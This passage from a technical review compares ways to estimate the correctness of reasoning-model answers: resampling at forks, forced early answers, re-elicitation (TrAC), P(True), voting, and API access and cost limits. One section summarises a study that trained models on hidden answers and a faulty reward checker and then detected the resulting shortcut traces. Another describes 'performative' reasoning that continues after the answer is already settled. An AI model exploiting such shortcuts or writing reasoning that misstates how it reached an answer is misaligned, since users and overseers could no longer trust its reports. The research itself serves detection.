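In one HotpotQA trace, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common answer among sampled continuations until the 34th token. There the model wrongly identified an actress born on a certain date as Mia Sara, and almost all later continuations ended with that name. The probability of this wrong answer and the model's stated confidence in it were both close to 100 percent. Robin Tunney was the most common answer among 300 complete responses sampled from the start, so comparing complete traces would have exposed the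 error.

Some turning points fell on unexpected tokens, such as an opening bracket in a word problem. Bigelow and colleagues also found almost no relation between a token's probability and its chance of being a turning point, and many of the clearest turning points had high probabilities. This is surprising because, under the averaging rule, a nearly certain token cannot change the outcome much. The statistical model may have placed some breaks a few tokens away from the choices that caused them. A low token probability is still a poor guide to turning points, since most uncertain tokens affect only the wording.

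The researchers also estimated the chance of generating a whole trace without drawing a token that would greatly change the spread of answers. It averaged between 0.13 and 0.33, depending on the task, and they concluded that uncertainty estimates from a single sample may be very unstable. But the estimate of only 0.20 for the coin task is hard to reconcile with the finding that its answers hardly varied from the first token on. If nearly all continuations from the start give the same answer, tokens that lead to a different answer must be rare.

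The method used about a million tokens per trace, which cost roughly two dollars at GPT-3.5's prices, so the researchers analysed only about 30 questions for most tasks. When they repeated the analysis with 10 to 20 completions instead of 30, they found similar numbers of turning points.

### Using fewer or shorter continuations

In a follow-up, *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the movement in these curves is noise. They gave 100 multiple-choice questions to two 8-billion-parameter models and sampled 200 continuations for each likely token. They did this at every token for one model and at every sentence for the other, which writes longer traces. The dataset took 1.77 billion tokens, or about 9 million per trace.

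With this many samples, the curves became smooth except at a few sharp forks. Differences between repeated estimates shrank almost exactly in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, as expected if they come from sampling. Much of the jaggedness in a curve based on 20 or 30 samples is therefore sampling noise rather than the effect of individual tokens.

Since neighbouring positions usually have nearly the same spread of answers, Bigelow and colleagues could pool samples across positions. Their program first finds the likely forks, then averages neighbouring positions between them. When they resampled at every fourth token, pooling made five samples per likely token about as accurate as 25 without it, and 30 about as accurate as 100. Pooling no longer helped with 100 samples. It was also slightly less accurate than the raw data near the largest forks, where the share of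 answers changed by 0.20 or more. Resampling at every sixteenth token instead of every fourth more than doubled the error near forks, in effect missing them.

Gani and colleagues save tokens by shortening the continuations. Their estimator samples ten continuations of at most 200 tokens at each of up to 20 steps, so it generates at most 40,000 tokens per trace. That is about 4 percent of what Forking Paths used, although a judge model also has to read up to 200 continuations.

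Most of these continuations are too short to reach a final answer, so the score only measures whether the model would take the same step again. The score can differ greatly from the value of the prefix. If a problem has several good solutions, the ten continuations may all take different routes and still lead to the right answer. If the model has misread the question, all ten may repeat the same wrong step. Each step's score also has a standard error of up to 0.16. Averaging over 20 steps reduces the sampling error to about 0.035, so the method is better for scoring a whole trace than for finding one decisive step.

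### Early settling and late settling

Forced answers are short enough that researchers can request one after every sentence of a trace. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, did this with three reasoning models on competition mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. After each sentence, they recorded the model's answer and the probability of its most likely first answer token, which they used as a measure of confidence. They call the sentence with the largest rise in confidence the commitment boundary.

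Across 3,119 traces from GPT-OSS-20B, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. After the boundary, confidence never fell back below the midpoint between its level without reasoning and its level with the full trace. The boundary came after 13 to 23 percent of the tokens for a Gemma 4 model, depending on the dataset, and after 43 to 68 percent for GPT-OSS-20B. Much of what the models wrote after the boundary was hedging and rechecking.

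The choice of traces helps explain why the pattern is so clear. Scalena and colleagues left out every trace where the model could already answer correctly without reasoning. Of the rest, they kept only those where the full reasoning raised the probability of the correct answer by at least 0.5. Nearly all the remaining traces must therefore have ended correctly, so we can learn little from the results about how a model settles on a wrong answer.

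Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, found that answers settled much later. He used three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, saved at successive stages of training, and 77 addition problems with four or six digits. Each version wrote a trace for every problem, then answered from cut points in all 231 traces. He counted an answer as settled at a cut only if it was correct there and at every later cut.

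By this definition, the share of traces with a settled answer depended on which model version wrote the trace and which one answered. It ranged from 0 to 18.8 percent halfway through the trace, from 0 to 44.4 percent at 80 percent of the way through, and from 40.0 to 84.4 percent at the end. Many of the models could answer correctly before any reasoning, stopped doing so once the reasoning began, and did so again near the end.

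The studies' results differ partly because their definitions differ. Suppose a trace has ten evenly spaced cut points, and the forced answer is right at the first, wrong at the second to fifth, right at the sixth and seventh, wrong at the eighth, and right at the last two. The first correct answer comes at 10 percent of the trace and the largest rise in confidence may come at 60 percent, but by Dalton's definition the answer is settled only at 90 percent. A single badly formatted reply late in the trace can delay settling in his measure, but it would hardly affect where the largest rise occurs.

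The problems differ as well. In written addition, the model works out one column at a time, so the complete sum isn't written until the last column. In a competition problem, the model may find the answer halfway and spend the rest of the trace checking it. Dalton also used a model whose developers trained it to be brief, which leaves less text after the answer. He included many problems that the models could solve without reasoning, almost the reverse of the other study's selection.

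The model also affects where the boundary falls. Scalena and colleagues found that it moved more between model families than between datasets. For GPT-OSS-20B, it often fell in the second half of the trace, fairly close to Dalton's result. Neither study applied both definitions to the same traces, so the sizes of the separate effects of definition and model are unknown.

### Why an early stable answer is ambiguous

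An answer may stop changing early in a trace for several reasons. If the problem was easy and the model could answer it correctly from the start, a high confidence score makes sense. If the model finished its reasoning early and went on writing, the answer is as reliable as that reasoning. The model may also have settled on the answer for some other reason, such as a hint, and then written an argument for it. An answer taken from a hint is only as reliable as the hint.

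Forcing a model to answer before it reasons helps to identify easy problems, although the model may also give a common wrong answer at that point. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces*, found evidence that reasoning often finishes before the text does. They had a language model mark the removable text after the conclusion in 4,780 traces that ended correctly. The final answer became more predictable to a model reading the trace as they added sentences up to the conclusion, then less predictable as they added the text after it. Confidence may therefore fall late in a trace because the model kept exploring a problem it had already solved.

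To study the case of a model that settles first and argues afterwards, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, deliberately gave three small models shortcuts on mathematics and code problems. They used three settings:

- The prompt said that a Stanford professor thought the answer was a certain value, which was the correct one.
- The researchers trained the model on problems with the answer hidden in the prompt, for example as the question's index number.
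- The researchers trained the model with a faulty checker that also rewarded certain wrong answers, such as any number divisible by 5.

The paper labels a trace as a shortcut if its answer passes with the hint or the faulty checker but fails without it. At the end of each reasoning step, the paper closes the reasoning and computes the entropy of the first answer token. It treats low entropy throughout the trace, especially early on, as the sign of a shortcut.

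On mathematics, this score separated shortcut traces from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.83 for the professor's hint, 0.86 to 0.94 for the hidden answer, and 0.90 to 0.95 for the faulty checker. These figures don't measure how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. On code, where answers are longer and their first token is less informative, the AUROC was 0.64 to 0.77. Sampling eight answers at each step gave similar results on mathematics and slightly worse ones on code, but took about 4 seconds per question instead of 0.2 to 0.4.

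Early confidence can be a reason to look for a hint or a flaw in training, but it can't show whether the answer is right. In these settings, the early confident shortcut answers that relied on the professor's hint were all correct, because the hint was correct, while those that relied on the faulty checker were all wrong. Zhang and colleagues kept only difficult mathematics questions. In ordinary use, many early confident answers would come from easy questions, and the method would flag them too.

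### Reasoning that continues after the answer is decided

Reasoning is sometimes called performative when a model has already settled on an answer but writes as if it were still deciding. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for this in nine open models on seven benchmarks without interrupting the traces. At each step, they applied the model's output layer to its hidden states, a technique called the logit lens, to get the probability of the correct answer's token. They counted the model as committed when this probability was above 0.3, and compared that with whether the text had already mentioned the answer.

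The written reasoning and the hidden answer signal agreed on only 61.9 percent of steps on average. Agreement ranged from 4.4 percent for one model on planning problems to 91.4 percent for another on logic problems. The researchers sorted 168,302 mismatches into five overlapping types. In the most common type, which covered 58.0 percent of mismatches, the written reasoning continued while the signal hardly changed.

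Li and colleagues also changed the text, because a steady signal doesn't prove that the text was useless. Replacing the reasoning at steps that belonged only to this type changed accuracy by just 0.2 percentage points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. In another test, they cut traces short and asked for an answer. Accuracy was 7.8 points higher when they cut at one of these steps than at a random step. The replacement test is stronger evidence, because steps after the model has settled tend to come late in the trace, and a later cut leaves more reasoning in place.

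The method needs the correct answer, so it can't score answers in deployment. It also can't detect when a model has settled on a wrong answer, the case that matters most for uncertainty estimation. Li and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Boppana and colleagues that performative reasoning was more common on easy tasks. Some of it may therefore be harmless explanation of an answer the model had already reached.

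### When the interruption changes the answer

The main objection to forced answers is that cutting the trace short puts the model in a situation it would not have reached by itself, so its reply may be a partial result or a guess. Scalena and colleagues accept that the answer cue pushes the model to answer when it might have kept reasoning.

Dalton provides the clearest evidence for the objection, from a separate test on 100 additions with two or four digits. The table shows how often two versions of the model answered correctly from their own traces.

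| Version | No reasoning | Trace cut at two thirds | Complete trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 99% | 19% | 89% |
| After all training | 98% | 17% | 95% |

The models could do almost all of these sums without writing anything, yet they got about four in five wrong when cut off two thirds of the way through their working. Dalton suggests that a half-finished sum can shift the output towards intermediate results, even if the information needed for the answer is still available inside the model.

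The value of these prefixes was much higher than the forced answers suggest. When the models wrote the traces normally, 90 and 97 of the 100 ended correctly. By the averaging rule, fresh continuations from the two-thirds point should end correctly about as often. A forced answer can therefore give an estimate of about 0.2 where a set of continuations from the same cut gives about 0.9, and the continuations better predict what the model will eventually return.

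Several controls partly answer the objection that the boundary is only a product of the cue. In one, Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's traces for AIME problems. The model kept its original answer in 61 percent of runs when they changed 20 percent of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95 percent when they changed 20 percent of those after it. Changing 50 percent lowered these figures to 27 and 72 percent.

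This supports the idea that the earlier reasoning matters more, but the comparison is uneven. In the first condition, the researchers removed everything after the boundary, so the model had no later text to help it recover. In the second, the model still had the undamaged reasoning from before the boundary. The later text could still affect the result, since damaging half of its numbers changed 28 percent of the answers.

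Reading hidden states avoids the interruption, but the information a classifier finds in them may not affect the answer. Dalton trained classifiers to detect whether a column of the sum received a carry. At the end of the prompt, they were right 71 to 74 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for always guessing the more common case. But when he pushed the hidden states towards the opposite carry, the models' preferred answers did not change measurably more than after random pushes of the same size. Li and colleagues had more success by removing the signal for the answer token from the hidden states. For one model, this changed whether the answer was correct in up to 55 percent of cases, although that test used only 20 problems and they reported the strongest of four settings.

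A more direct check is to sample a few continuations at cut points where the forced answer differs from the final one. If nearly all of them reach the final answer, the forced answer reflects an unfinished calculation, not doubt. Ten continuations are enough to distinguish a 0.9 probability of reaching the final answer from a 0.2 probability, but not to detect a change of 0.1.

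## Asking again for the answer after a finished trace

Re-elicitation means asking for the answer a second time, only after the reasoning is finished. This avoids the misleading replies that come from interrupting a calculation. If the second answer differs from the first, that suggests that something went wrong between the reasoning and the answer, or that the reasoning never reached a clear conclusion.

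Yu and colleagues built a scoring method on this idea and called it TrAC, for trace-conditioned answer consistency.

1. Let the model solve the problem once, at temperature 0.7. Store the reasoning, the returned answer and the token probabilities.
2. Take the question and the finished reasoning without the returned answer, add the marker that ends the reasoning, and append the cue "The final answer is".
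3. Let the model write greedily for at most 16 tokens.
4. Record whether the new answer matches the returned one (1 or 0). Also record four log-probabilities for the new answer: the average over all its tokens, the average over its first two, that of the first token and that of the least probable token.
5. Compute a profile of 27 numbers from the token probabilities of the original response.
6. Combine all 32 numbers into one score with a logistic model fitted on graded answers.

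The profile contains the average log-probability and entropy in each of eight equal parts of the response, plus 11 summaries. The summaries include the slope, the average over the last 30 tokens and the share of tokens with a probability below about 0.135. The profile resembles the one that Grünefeld and colleagues tested but needs no gradients, so it takes almost no computation.

The logistic model computes

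u = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · φ + b)))

where φ is the list of 32 numbers, w holds a weight for each and b is a constant. Fitting chooses the weights that bring u close to 1 for right answers and close to 0 for wrong ones. The language model itself doesn't change.

The two answers matched for 87.6 percent of correct traces and 24.7 percent of incorrect ones. At these rates, a system that is right 80 percent of the time overall would be right 93 percent of the time when the answers match and 40 percent of the time when they don't, so a mismatch makes an error more likely but doesn't prove one.

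### A slip that re-elicitation catches

Yu and colleagues illustrate the method with the equation 3(x − 2) = 24 and made-up scores. The trace divides both sides by 3 to get x − 2 = 8, then adds 2 to get x = 10. But the model returns 8, which it copied from the middle of the trace.

When asked again, the model writes 10, with an average log-probability of −0.06, or a probability of about 0.94 per token. This differs from the returned answer, 8, so the match is 0 and the logistic model gives the returned answer a score of 0.08. If the model had returned 10 the first time, the match would be 1 and the score 0.94. Token confidence might miss this slip, because 8 already appears in the working and the model can give it a high probability when copying it.

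Re-elicitation tests whether the answer follows from the trace, not whether the trace is right. The example suits this test because the reasoning is right and only the last step fails. If the trace had subtracted 2 and concluded that x = 6, the model would probably answer 6 both times and get a high score.

A model may also repeat a wrong conclusion that its own working contradicts. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models correct worked solutions to school word problems, but with a wrong answer in the last line. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters repeated the wrong answer in 63 to 100 percent of cases. The rate was 30 percent for Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, and about 1 percent for a Qwen model with 32 billion. When a small model gives the same answer a second time, it may therefore be doing little more than copying the first.

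### Asking for a judgement instead

P(True) also adds a short request after the answer, but it asks the model to judge the answer instead of answering again. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) introduced the method. The prompt offers the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and the score is the probability the model assigns to the first.

For the equation above, P(True) would show the model the proposed answer 6, which it could reject because 3 × (6 − 2) is 12. Re-elicitation can't do this when the trace concludes that x = 6. But P(True) depends on how well the model can check its own work. In the 2022 experiments, its values were poorly calibrated without worked examples in the prompt, and typically close to 0.5. Showing the model five sampled answers before asking about one of them helped considerably on short-answer tasks, but less on code and word problems. That version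 also requires extra sampling, and part of its benefit may come from showing the model how much the samples agree.

Later results vary widely. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, compared P(True) with the average log-probability of the chosen option on two multiple-choice tests. On school science questions, P(True) raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's AUROC from 0.555 to 0.886. On questions about common misconceptions, it raised the same model's AUROC from 0.593 to 0.667 but lowered that of a reasoning-trained DeepSeek model from 0.614 to 0.494. P(True)'s AUROC for TinyLlama was 0.363, so the model tended to give its wrong answers a higher probability of being true than its right ones. A model that has learned a misconception may well judge it to be true when asked to check.

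P(True) is also weak at comparing responses to the same question. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, measured this for five reasoning models on four mathematics and science benchmarks. The AUROC of P(True) within a problem averaged 0.566 across the 20 model-benchmark pairs, ranging from 0.441 to 0.724. They averaged 0.688 by cutting each trace at three quarters of its length, having the model finish it again, and checking whether the answer stayed the same, but this requires the model to rewrite the last quarter of the trace. Yu and colleagues scored only one response per question, so it isn't known how well re-elicitation would do on this task.

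### The comparison on mathematics

Yu and colleagues tested six reasoning models on five benchmarks: school word problems (GSM8K), 500 competition problems (MATH500), technical quantitative problems (Minerva), olympiad problems and 60 AIME problems. The models were three sizes of Qwen3, Qwen3.5-9B, Phi-4-reasoning and Ministral-3-14B-Reasoning. The table gives averages over the 30 combinations of model and benchmark, except the times, which are for Qwen3-8B alone.

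| Method | AUROC | AURC | Error rate in the most confident 10% | Time, relative to one trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability | 0.672 | 0.322 | 27.2% | 1.00 |
| P(True) | 0.783 | 0.243 | 10.6% | about 1.00 |
| Token profile alone | 0.789 | 0.255 | 15.3% | 1.00 |
| Re-elicitation alone | 0.834 | 0.230 | 12.9% | 1.02 |
| Trained voting score, eight traces | 0.871 | 0.209 | 7.9% | 2.16 |
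| Self-consistency, eight traces | 0.878 | 0.205 | 7.2% | 2.39 |
| TrAC | 0.894 | 0.198 | 5.5% | 1.02 |
| TrAC plus votes, eight traces | 0.916 | 0.188 | 4.5% | 2.41 |

TrAC is clearly better than the other methods that use one trace. Its average AUROC lead over self-consistency is small, at 0.016 (95 percent confidence interval 0.010 to 0.022). Its AUROC was higher in 19 of the 30 combinations, equal in one and lower in ten. About three quarters of the lead comes from one model, Qwen3.5-9B, and the average lead for the other five models is about 0.005.

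This comparison uses the vote share of the most common answer but labels the first trace's answer as correct or incorrect, even though the score and label must refer to the same answer. Yu and colleagues also tested the share of votes for the first trace's answer, but its AUROC was lower, at 0.867, so the mismatch didn't put voting at a disadvantage.

TrAC's largest lead over voting was on school word problems, with an AUROC of 0.896 against 0.849, but re-elicitation contributed less there than the token profile, scoring 0.741 alone against the profile's 0.855. For Qwen3-14B, re-elicitation alone was at chance, at 0.490, while the full method reached 0.896. That model got 96.5 percent of the problems right, which left only 28 errors to rank. On olympiad problems, re-elicitation did better than the profile, 0.905 against 0.843. Voting was slightly ahead of TrAC on MATH500 and Minerva.

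The comparison doesn't include the model's stated confidence on its own. Del and colleagues tested stated confidence on other models and found that, in mathematics, it had an AUROC of 0.713 with one trace, compared with 0.794 for an eight-trace vote. Averaging stated confidence with vote share raised the AUROC to 0.842 with only two traces and 0.884 with eight. These results can't be compared directly with TrAC's because the models and questions differ, but the combined method needs no graded examples or token probabilities.

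### Whether the training explains the lead

TrAC learns from graded answers and a plain vote does not, so some of TrAC's lead could come from the training. To check this, Yu and colleagues trained a logistic model on the votes, using the same labels as TrAC. Its inputs were the vote share, the entropy of the answers, the winner's margin, the token profile and the answer's likelihood. The model's AUROC was 0.871, slightly below the plain vote's 0.878.

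This comparison shows that labels alone don't produce TrAC's result, but the trained score is a weak baseline. It did worse than one of its own inputs, so it probably fitted noise. On GSM8K, it also did worse than the token profile it included, scoring 0.845 against 0.855. A simpler trained vote with two or three inputs would be a harder test.

TrAC's results under transfer are better evidence. In the main test, Yu and colleagues trained and tested the logistic model on the same dataset and language model, but on different questions. When they left out the target dataset and trained on the other four, average AUROC was 0.897, no worse than in the main test. When they left out the target language model instead, it was 0.884. An operator working on mathematics may therefore be able to reuse an existing logistic model, although transfer to Ministral and Qwen3.5 worked less well than within the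 Qwen3 family.

### How much the trace contributes

A second answer could predict correctness just by showing whether the question is easy. To measure this, Yu and colleagues asked for the second answer without the trace, and then with a trace from another problem.

| What the second request included | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The question and its own trace | 0.834 |
| The question alone | 0.734 |
| The question and a shuffled trace | 0.681 |

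The question alone provides about 70 percent of the improvement over chance. The trace adds another 0.100, a substantial gain. The shuffled trace is a less useful baseline than the question alone because wrong reasoning can mislead the model. In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026), Qwen3-4B was given the relevant evidence and answered 48.0 percent of questions correctly with its own trace, 37.9 percent with no trace and 7.2 percent with an unrelated one.

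Generating a new answer also worked better than rescoring the old one. Re-elicitation reached an AUROC of 0.834 using both the match and the probabilities, compared with 0.756 when the researchers only computed the probability of the returned answer after the cue. The match alone scored 0.751 and the probabilities alone 0.726. The probabilities are more informative alongside the match because a high probability can belong to a different answer, as with the 10 in the equation example. Adding P(True) raised AUROC to 0.859, which suggests that judging an answer and repeating it provide partly different information.

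Another control split the traces by whether the reasoning already contained the returned answer, which about 78 percent did. Re-elicitation scored 0.851 on those traces and 0.804 on the rest, while the full method scored 0.912 and 0.859. So the signal doesn't depend on finding the returned answer in the text. The model may still be copying, though, because it could copy a different answer from the trace and so produce a mismatch. A short number can also appear in the reasoning without being its conclusion. The equation example would count as containing the returned answer, since 8 appears in the working.

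### Errors on which all eight traces agree

Re-elicitation can rank answers even when a vote is unanimous. All eight traces agreed on 7,485 of the roughly 13,000 responses, and 243 of those answers were wrong. Re-elicitation ranked these 7,485 answers with an AUROC of 0.839, because the second answer can still vary in its probability and in whether it matches the first.

| Minimum vote share | Responses | Wrong | AUROC, voting | AUROC, re-elicitation |
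|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 8 | 9,744 | 924 | 0.806 | 0.895 |
| 6 of 8 | 9,036 | 574 | 0.729 | 0.876 |
| 7 of 8 | 8,173 | 334 | 0.598 | 0.851 |
| 8 of 8 | 7,485 | 243 | 0.500 | 0.839 |

Only 3.2 percent of the unanimous answers were wrong, so most warnings would still be false alarms. If the scores of right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged one in ten right answers would catch about 55 percent of the 243 errors, but about 85 percent of the flagged answers would be right. Those 243 errors are only about 6 percent of all the errors in the study, though the share could be much larger on harder questions or with models that give the same answer more often.

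Combining TrAC with the votes raised AUROC from 0.878 to 0.916 without generating another full trace. The combination did better than voting alone on most model-dataset pairs, but AUROC fell from 0.974 to 0.969 for Phi-4-reasoning on MATH500, and from 0.936 to 0.923 for Qwen3-4B.

### Unfinished traces and misread answers

The second answer differed from the first for three quarters of the incorrect traces. This is surprising, because a model that reads its own finished reasoning should usually repeat a wrong conclusion. One possible reason is that many of these traces never finished, or ended with an answer that the grading program couldn't read.

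The accuracy figures support the same conclusion. Qwen3-8B got 79.2 percent on MATH500 and 35.0 percent on the AIME problems. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 97.4 percent on MATH500 and 76.0 percent on AIME 2024 with reasoning switched on, and 87.4 percent on MATH500 even without reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B had the lowest accuracy of the six models on all five benchmarks, including 10 percent on AIME, although it is newer than the Qwen3 models. It also accounts for most of TrAC's lead over voting.

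Long traces often run into token limits. In tests by Althoubi, models in reasoning mode reached a limit of 32,768 tokens on 9 percent of AIME samples. Yu and colleagues list a token limit for the second answer but none for the original trace. Their logistic model receives an indicator for missing answers, so it could learn from it that a trace without an answer counts as wrong.

Misread answers can produce mismatches too. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used almost the same second request, but to extract answers from long responses. On a multiple-choice exam, this raised the measured accuracy of five reasoning models by 1.2 to 5.0 points over the best extraction rule for each. In one case, a rule mistook the C in a unit of measurement for the chosen option. When the two methods disagreed, human labels more often matched the answer from the second request.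 A mismatch may therefore mean that the model was right and the program misread its response, in which case the second answer is the better one to return.

If unfinished and unreadable traces explain much of the signal, a program could find many of the same errors without asking the model again, by checking whether each trace finished with a readable answer. Repeating the comparison on only the traces that did would show how much of the signal remains. The unanimous cases suggest that some would, since all eight traces presumably gave readable answers in those cases. Controlling for trace length gives similar evidence. Across 12 combinations, a classifier that used log-probability, entropy and trace length had an average AUROC of 0.844, and adding the re-elicitation signal raised it to 0.903. Among traces of similar length, the re-elicitation signal alone still had an AUROC of 0.737.

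The repeat runs raise a more serious doubt about the exact numbers. Yu and colleagues generated new traces with three random seeds for four of the 30 combinations. Re-elicitation averaged 0.769 in these runs, against 0.934 for the same four combinations in the main results. For Qwen3-8B on MATH500, it fell from 0.946 to 0.791. In separate runs that varied the temperature, re-elicitation with the same model scored 0.801 on Minerva at the default setting, against 0.693 in the main results, while the model's accuracy was much lower (30.7 against 47.8 percent). Re-elicitation still beat mean log-probability in all four seed tests. But these shifts are about ten times as large as TrAC's lead of 0.016 over voting, and the repeat runs didn't include voting, so it remains unclear whether TrAC ranks answers better than eight votes.

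### Outside mathematics

Voting was clearly better on other subjects. Yu and colleagues tested re-elicitation on graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) and on reasoning about dates, and report results for the five combinations with at least 15 wrong answers.

| Task and model | Mean log-probability | Re-elicitation | Self-consistency, eight traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, Qwen3-8B | 0.684 | 0.768 | 0.796 |
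| Science, Phi-4-reasoning | 0.589 | 0.648 | 0.745 |
| Science, Ministral | 0.572 | 0.589 | 0.753 |
| Dates, Qwen3-8B | 0.740 | 0.775 | 0.821 |
| Dates, Ministral | 0.306 | 0.645 | 0.841 |
| Average | 0.578 | 0.685 | 0.791 |

Re-elicitation did better than mean log-probability but worse than voting in every row. These figures don't include the token profile, so the full method might do somewhat better. A match may be weaker evidence on multiple-choice questions than on numerical ones, because unrelated guesses agree a quarter of the time when there are four options but almost never when the answer is a number.

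Logistic models fitted on mathematics also failed to transfer to these tasks, where they did worse than the best simpler score fitted in the same way. Yu and colleagues report a similar problem with risk guarantees. A threshold that kept the error rate below a target on familiar questions was no longer valid in a new domain, and more cautious versions accepted almost no answers. For tasks outside mathematics, an operator would need graded examples from the actual task, and even then eight votes may be the better score.

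### Checking the reported cost

The reported times can't be how long a user waits for a typical answer. MATH500 traces averaged 3,105 tokens and took a median of 1.205 seconds each, or about 2,600 tokens per second. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* gives the upper limit on generation speed for a single trace as memory bandwidth divided by the size of the model's weights. The researchers used one B200 chip, which has a bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second, based on the 64 that NVIDIA lists for a machine with eight of them. An 8-billion-parameter model in 16-bit format takes about 16 gigabytes, so the limit is about 500 tokens per second.

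At that speed, an average trace would take at least six seconds. The median could be 1.205 seconds only if the median trace had fewer than about 600 tokens. More likely, the server worked on many of the 64 test questions at once, and the researchers divided the total time among them.

Parallel processing also explains why eight traces took only 2.39 times as long as one. Running several traces together spreads the time spent waiting for memory over all of them (*Human-Less LLM Serving*, 2026). Eight traces still contain about eight times as many tokens, so TrAC saves much more than the running times indicate for an operator who pays by the token or whose chips are already busy.

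The figures for the second answer are also slightly inconsistent. The median times give a ratio of 1.03, not 1.02. The reported increases in tokens are 3.8 percent on GSM8K, 2.5 percent on MATH500 and 1.4 percent on olympiad problems. These come to between 69 and 90 tokens per trace, although the stated limit is 16. These figures may come from a version that asked for several answers per trace. Even at 90 tokens, the request uses far fewer tokens than seven more traces would.

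The low overhead depends on reusing the stored trace. With prefix caching switched off, the server had to reprocess the whole trace, and the ratio rose from 1.02 to 1.16. TrAC also needs token probabilities and a way to continue from the end of the reasoning, so it doesn't work with services that lack either.

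## Choosing and combining methods within a budget

Providers of the strongest commercial models do not share token probabilities or let users reopen a reasoning trace. The choice of method therefore usually depends more on what access is available than on how accurate each method is.

### What the services allow

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, developers must omit the log-probability and temperature settings from their requests. The service also drops the model's earlier reasoning if a user edits the conversation that came before it. That leaves no evident way to cut a reasoning trace short and have the model answer from the part that remains.

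Anthropic has similar restrictions. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the service ignores requests for log-probabilities and returns one completion per request, so eight votes take eight requests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* explains that the service also rejects any request that supplies the opening of the model's reply. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, users never receive the raw reasoning, only a summary or an empty field, and on several models the service may refuse a request to write the reasoning out in the reply.

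Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on its cloud platform, Vertex AI. Later, a user wrote in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests for them from Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had worked until that day and now returned an error. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt reported getting none from 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still supplied them. These are users' reports and don't cover Gemini 4, so it's worth sending that model a test request before planning to use it. According to *Gemini thinking*, Google encrypts the model's reasoning and offers an optional summary.

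Older models gave more access to log-probabilities. Thoria and colleagues could get the 20 most probable candidates per token from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user still got some log-probabilities from GPT-5.1, while other GPT-5 models returned an error that log-probabilities were not allowed with reasoning models. An open-weight model on the operator's own server has none of these limits, and Thoria and colleagues stored 200 candidates per token from the one they ran.

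| What the service withholds | Methods this rules out | Methods that still work |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Token confidence, P(True), the confidence of a forced answer | Votes, stated confidence, matching of forced answers |
| The full trace | Hedge counts, cut points within the reasoning | Votes, stated confidence |
| Continuing from a supplied prefix | Forced answers, continuations, re-elicitation | Token confidence, votes, stated confidence |

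A user of a fully closed service can still ask for the answer again in a new message. But the model can then copy its first answer from the conversation, so a match is weaker evidence than in re-elicitation.

Users can still estimate the length of a hidden reasoning trace from the billed output count, because Anthropic charges for every reasoning token. Length is a useful baseline on open-ended mathematics, and estimating it this way adds no cost.

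### Tokens, money and waiting time

Let T be the number of tokens in a trace, K the number of traces, m the number of cut points, a the length of a short answer, and C the number of continuations from each cut point. The extra tokens that each method generates are:

- token confidence: 0
- re-elicitation: a
- forced answers: m × a
- agreement: (K − 1) × T
- continuations: m × C × T/2

The last formula has T/2 because evenly spaced cut points leave, on average, half the trace to write. Forced short answers and continuations also require the model to read the prefix again, unless the server has stored it. If it hasn't, the forced answers add m × T/2 tokens of reading.

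The table compares costs for a trace of 4,000 tokens and short answers of 16 tokens. It uses Anthropic's list prices for Claude Fable 5.2: $8 per million tokens read, $40 per million generated and $0.20 per million reread from the cache. Methods that reopen a trace can't be used with Claude, so their costs are included only for comparison.

| Method | Tokens generated | Tokens reread | Cost with caching | Cost without caching |
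|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-elicitation | 16 | 4,000 | $0.001 | $0.03 |
| 20 forced answers | 320 | 40,000 | $0.02 | $0.33 |
| One further trace | 4,000 | 0 | $0.16 | $0.16 |
| Seven further traces | 28,000 | 0 | $1.12 | $1.12 |
| Ten continuations from each of 20 points | 400,000 | 400,000 | $16.08 | $19.20 |

The original trace costs another $0.16. The figures leave out the question, which is usually short, and any charge for storing text in the cache.

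Twenty forced answers cost about an eighth as much as a second trace with caching, but twice as much without it. The model writes only 320 tokens for these answers, but without caching it also has to read the equivalent of ten full traces. An operator who can't rely on caching should use fewer cut points. With four, the model would write 64 tokens and read 8,000, at a cost of about $0.07.

Waiting time need not rise in proportion to the number of tokens, because separate requests can run at the same time. If a model writes 100 tokens per second, one trace takes 40 seconds. Eight traces started together take as long as the slowest of them, or about 40 seconds, while eight in a row take more than five minutes. The 200 continuations use a hundred times as many tokens as the trace itself, but they would add only about 39 seconds if the server could run them all at once.

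Re-elicitation can start only after the trace finishes, but it then adds well under a second of generation time. Methods that check one trace before deciding whether to sample more use fewer tokens but take longer. In this example, a doubtful question would take 80 seconds instead of 40.

Some services also charge less for delayed results. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists a 50 percent discount for batch processing, which suits an operator scoring stored answers overnight but not one with a user waiting.

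### Two traces with a stated confidence

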